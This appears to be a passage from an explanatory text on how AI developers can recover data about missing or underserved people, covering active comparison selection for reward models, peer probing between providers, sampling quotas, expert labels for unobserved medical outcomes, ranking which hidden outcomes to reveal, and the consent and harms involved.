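1. Thirty language models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
2. A reward model predicts a score for each answer. It is really a group of small models, and the spread of their predictions measures how uncertain the score is.
3. A selection rule picks two answers to each prompt.
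4. A judge says which is better.
5. The system retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.

The researchers tested the selection rules by training the same language model on each rule's comparisons and measuring its average score on four benchmarks. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and tested it on a separate benchmark. The table shows the gains over the starting scores of 0.506 and 0.290.

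| How the rule picks two answers | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair it is most uncertain about | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules are new. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original data set. The rule that looks for the two best answers comes from earlier work on learning from comparisons, and it did worse than random selection on both measures. It often finds two strong answers, and the model learns little from comparing them.

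These gains are in the number of judgements, and the system still has to generate thirty answers to every prompt. Drawing on many models also supplies answers that the developer's own model never gives. But it doesn't bring in absent people, because the prompts came from existing collections and the judge was another language model, which scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. If a collection has no questions from Welsh-speaking farmers, choosing among the answers won't add any. Melikidze and colleagues suggest actively choosing prompts too, and adding human judges.

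### Learning from other providers

People who left one provider may be using another, whose model has learned from them. To remedy the overspecialisation their theorem predicts, Narang and colleagues propose peer probing, a two-stage method in which a provider learns from other providers' models.

1. The provider draws *n* queries from the whole population, including people who don't use it. It sends each query to one or more other providers and stores the median of their answers as a label.
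2. It then trains on its own users as usual, but adds training steps on the stored labels. A weight, *p*, sets how much these count.

The labels have to be good, and there are four situations in which the method guarantees this.

| What the provider knows | What must be true of the models it asks | Whom it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | More than half are close to the best single model | Everyone |
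| Which provider leads the market | The leader has a low error on the whole population | The leader |
| A group worth asking | More than half the group are close to the best single model | The group |
| Which provider each person habitually uses | Each has learned to serve its own habitual users | That person's provider |

In the last case, every provider can be poor on the population as a whole, because the method combines their specialities. Given enough queries, the provider's full-population risk is at most a constant times

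$$\frac{p+1}{p}\,\varepsilon + B,$$

where *ε* is the risk of the best single model and *B* is the average squared error of the labels. At *p* = 0.2 the first term is 6*ε*, and at *p* = 1 it is 2*ε*. A larger *p* can't reduce *B*.

The researchers tested the last case on the census and film data described earlier, with one provider probing and the others learning as usual. On the census data, the probing provider's accuracy at predicting who had a job rose from about 60% to 78% at *p* = 0.8, within about one point of a model trained on everyone. Its squared error on film ratings fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. In a separate census test with a population of 38,221, just 50 queries were enough to reach about 78% accuracy, compared with about 68% for five queries and 79% for 100. Probing still helped when the provider sent some queries to the wrong peer.

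But a provider can improve its results on the whole population by serving its own users much worse. In the example used to prove the overspecialisation theorem, provider A served 1% of people perfectly and had a full-population risk of 99. If it probes with *p* = 0.2, direct calculation gives a risk of 1.2, close to the best possible 0.99. But the error for its own 1% rises from zero to 89, and the other 99% already had a provider that served them perfectly. This happens because the model has only one slope and can't fit both groups. A more flexible model could learn to fit new people and still fit the original users.

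Peer probing also copies any error that the providers share, because it can only spread knowledge that some provider already has. The median protects against a few bad answers, but if all five providers misunderstand a Welsh idiom, their median answer will be wrong too. *B* is then large for Welsh speakers, so the guarantee is of little use to them. Knowing which providers people usually use doesn't help with someone who has given up on all of them.

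It is also hard to draw queries from the whole population. Narang and colleagues argue that a developer can generate prompts or collect them from public websites such as Reddit, but people missing from a chatbot's logs may also be missing from Reddit.

### Panels, experts and quotas

A developer has to ask people to learn what no provider knows. A recruited panel, unlike a sample of usage logs, can include former users and people who never tried the product. Panel members could try the product on their own tasks and report what went wrong. To measure a failure rate of about 30% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 320 people from each group it studies. A panel is therefore practical for a few dozen languages but expensive for thousands.

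Quotas are cheaper because they only change which existing records a developer uses. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta picks conversations with its AI characters for training and annotation. It first thins out prompts that are nearly the same, which raises the share of unusual ones. Then it applies these limits and checks:

- No character supplies more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is.
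- At least 10% are at their first turn, because first impressions matter.
- Meta monitors region, language, conversation length and what the user was trying to do. It adjusts the mix to match either its overall traffic or a target.

If 0.1% of conversations are in some language, a sample of 10,000 conversations that matches traffic contains ten in that language, and the next sample will contain fewer if speakers leave. Setting a target of 1% for that language would raise the number to 100, as long as that many exist. The first-turn minimum also helps, since it guarantees some data from people who may never come back.

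Another of Meta's criteria could work against underserved groups. It prioritises prompts that the model interprets and answers well, because they provide clearer training signals. Prompts in a badly served dialect would tend to score low on this criterion. Meta partly offsets this in reinforcement learning by favouring prompts whose answers get low or widely varying scores.

Experts can estimate outcomes that nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew life support or another fatal problem intervened, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered. For each of these patients, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had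 continued.

The researchers then trained models to predict recovery, with varying emphasis on the experts' estimates and on known poor outcomes. The table shows three of these models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
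|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate emphasis | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong emphasis | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models rank patients with known outcomes equally well, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would see no difference between them. But the model that agrees most with the experts has a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for giving every patient a 50% chance. It agrees with the experts largely because it predicts a poor outcome for almost everybody.

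It isn't clear which model is best for the patients with unknown outcomes, because the experts may be wrong or may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. Expert labels are more reliable for a chatbot, because a fluent Welsh speaker can read an answer and see that it is ungrammatical. The speaker would still have to guess whether the grammar was why other people left.

### Ranking the outcomes worth revealing

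Sometimes a missing outcome can be found with extra effort. A hospital can trace patients who went elsewhere for treatment, and a chatbot company can ask users who didn't rate an answer whether it helped. Mansouri works out which of these outcomes to look up first to determine how bad a model's worst errors are.

The measure of those errors is the average loss among, say, the worst 5% of cases. Since some outcomes are hidden, this average could lie anywhere in a range. As in the stockout example, a number Γ limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and recorded cases that look alike. For a loss threshold that marks the start of the tail, the value of revealing an outcome is proportional to

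$$\frac{s \times d}{\kappa}.$$

Here *s* is the width of the range that Γ allows for the probability of the outcome, *d* is how much the loss above the threshold depends on the outcome, and *κ* is the cost of revealing the outcome. The developer starts with the highest value and works down until the remaining range is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Mansouri proves that this is the cheapest way to reach a given range for a fixed model and threshold.

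The table gives an invented example with Γ = 2, a threshold of 0.6 and equal costs. The loss is the squared error of the predicted probability of default, and the predictions match the default rates among similar recorded cases.

| Predicted chance of default | Possible chance if hidden | Loss above 0.6 if the person defaults | Value of revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33–67% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 11–33% | 0.04 | 0.009 |
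| 10% | 5–18% | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| 2% | 1–4% | 0.36 | 0.010 |

Revealing the outcome of the most uncertain case is worth nothing here, because the loss is 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults. The 10% case is the most valuable to reveal, because a default is reasonably likely and would make the prediction badly wrong. If revealing the 10% case cost three times as much as revealing any of the others, the 2% case would come first.

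Mansouri tested the ranking on LendingClub loans with known outcomes, after hiding about 55% of them in 20 different ways. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% for revealing the same number at random. When Mansouri retrained the model after each batch, selecting outcomes by rank led to a slightly lower loss in the worst cases than selecting them at random (0.854 against 0.868), but a slightly higher average loss (0.136 against 0.135).

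A model can be bad even when its risk is known precisely. For example, a model that always predicts 50% has a squared error of exactly 0.25 for everyone, so its risk is known without revealing any outcomes. The ranking also covers only people on a list whose outcomes already exist. It leaves out rejected applicants, who have no repayment record to look up, and people who never used the product, who aren't on the list.

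### Who pays, who agrees and who declines

Collecting missing data can harm the people it is about. A newspaper seller who orders too many papers bears the loss, but when a lender accepts a risky applicant, some of the loss falls on the borrower, who may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Of the 1,967 applicants whom Monedo approved at random, about 1,300 fell at least three months behind.

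A lender can reply that refusals also do harm, since about 670 of those borrowers did not fall that far behind, and most would probably have been refused otherwise. It can also make the experimental loans small, charge no penalties and keep defaults off credit records. But if borrowers know that default has no consequences, they may repay less often, and the data will no longer show how an ordinary loan would turn out. Random release on bail is much harder to defend, because a mistake could injure somebody else. Researchers can get some of the same information by comparing lenient and strict judges, without releasing anyone as an experiment. When a chatbot tries an unusual answer, it usually does little harm, and the developer can exclude medical questions and other cases where the harm could be greater.

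Privacy is a particular problem for small groups. If Meta set a target that made conversations in a rare language ten times as common in its sample, each speaker's conversations would be ten times as likely to reach an annotator. Meta runs automatic checks for identifying details before annotation, but in a small community, the events someone describes may still reveal who they are. A developer can ask users for permission before including their conversations. Those who refuse will be missing from the data, perhaps for reasons related to what they would have said, so the developer should at least record how many people in each group refused.

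Paying participants raises the numbers but may attract people with spare time and little interest in the task. A developer can measure this effect by drawing a random sample of the population and varying the payment at random. Suppose 20% of people take part for $5 and 30% of them find that the assistant fails, while 60% take part for $50 and 45% of them find that it fails. If payment doesn't change what people report, and everyone who would accept $5 would also accept $50, the failure rate among those who needed the larger payment is

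$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 0.30}{0.4} = 52.5\%.$$

The $5 panel therefore understated the failure rate among everyone willing to take part for $50, which was 45%. Outcomes for the 40% who refused even $50 are still unknown, so the rate for the whole population could be from 27% to 67%.

Some people don't want an AI company to serve or record them. They may object to the technology, or belong to a community that wants to control recordings of its own language. Treating their absence as a gap to fill would override that choice. But other organisations may still use the system on them, for instance when a bank's telephone line accepts only speech. A community could test the speech recogniser itself, keep the recordings and give the developer only the error rates. If it declines, the developer can say that nobody has tested the product on that group, and the bank can still have staff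 answer calls.
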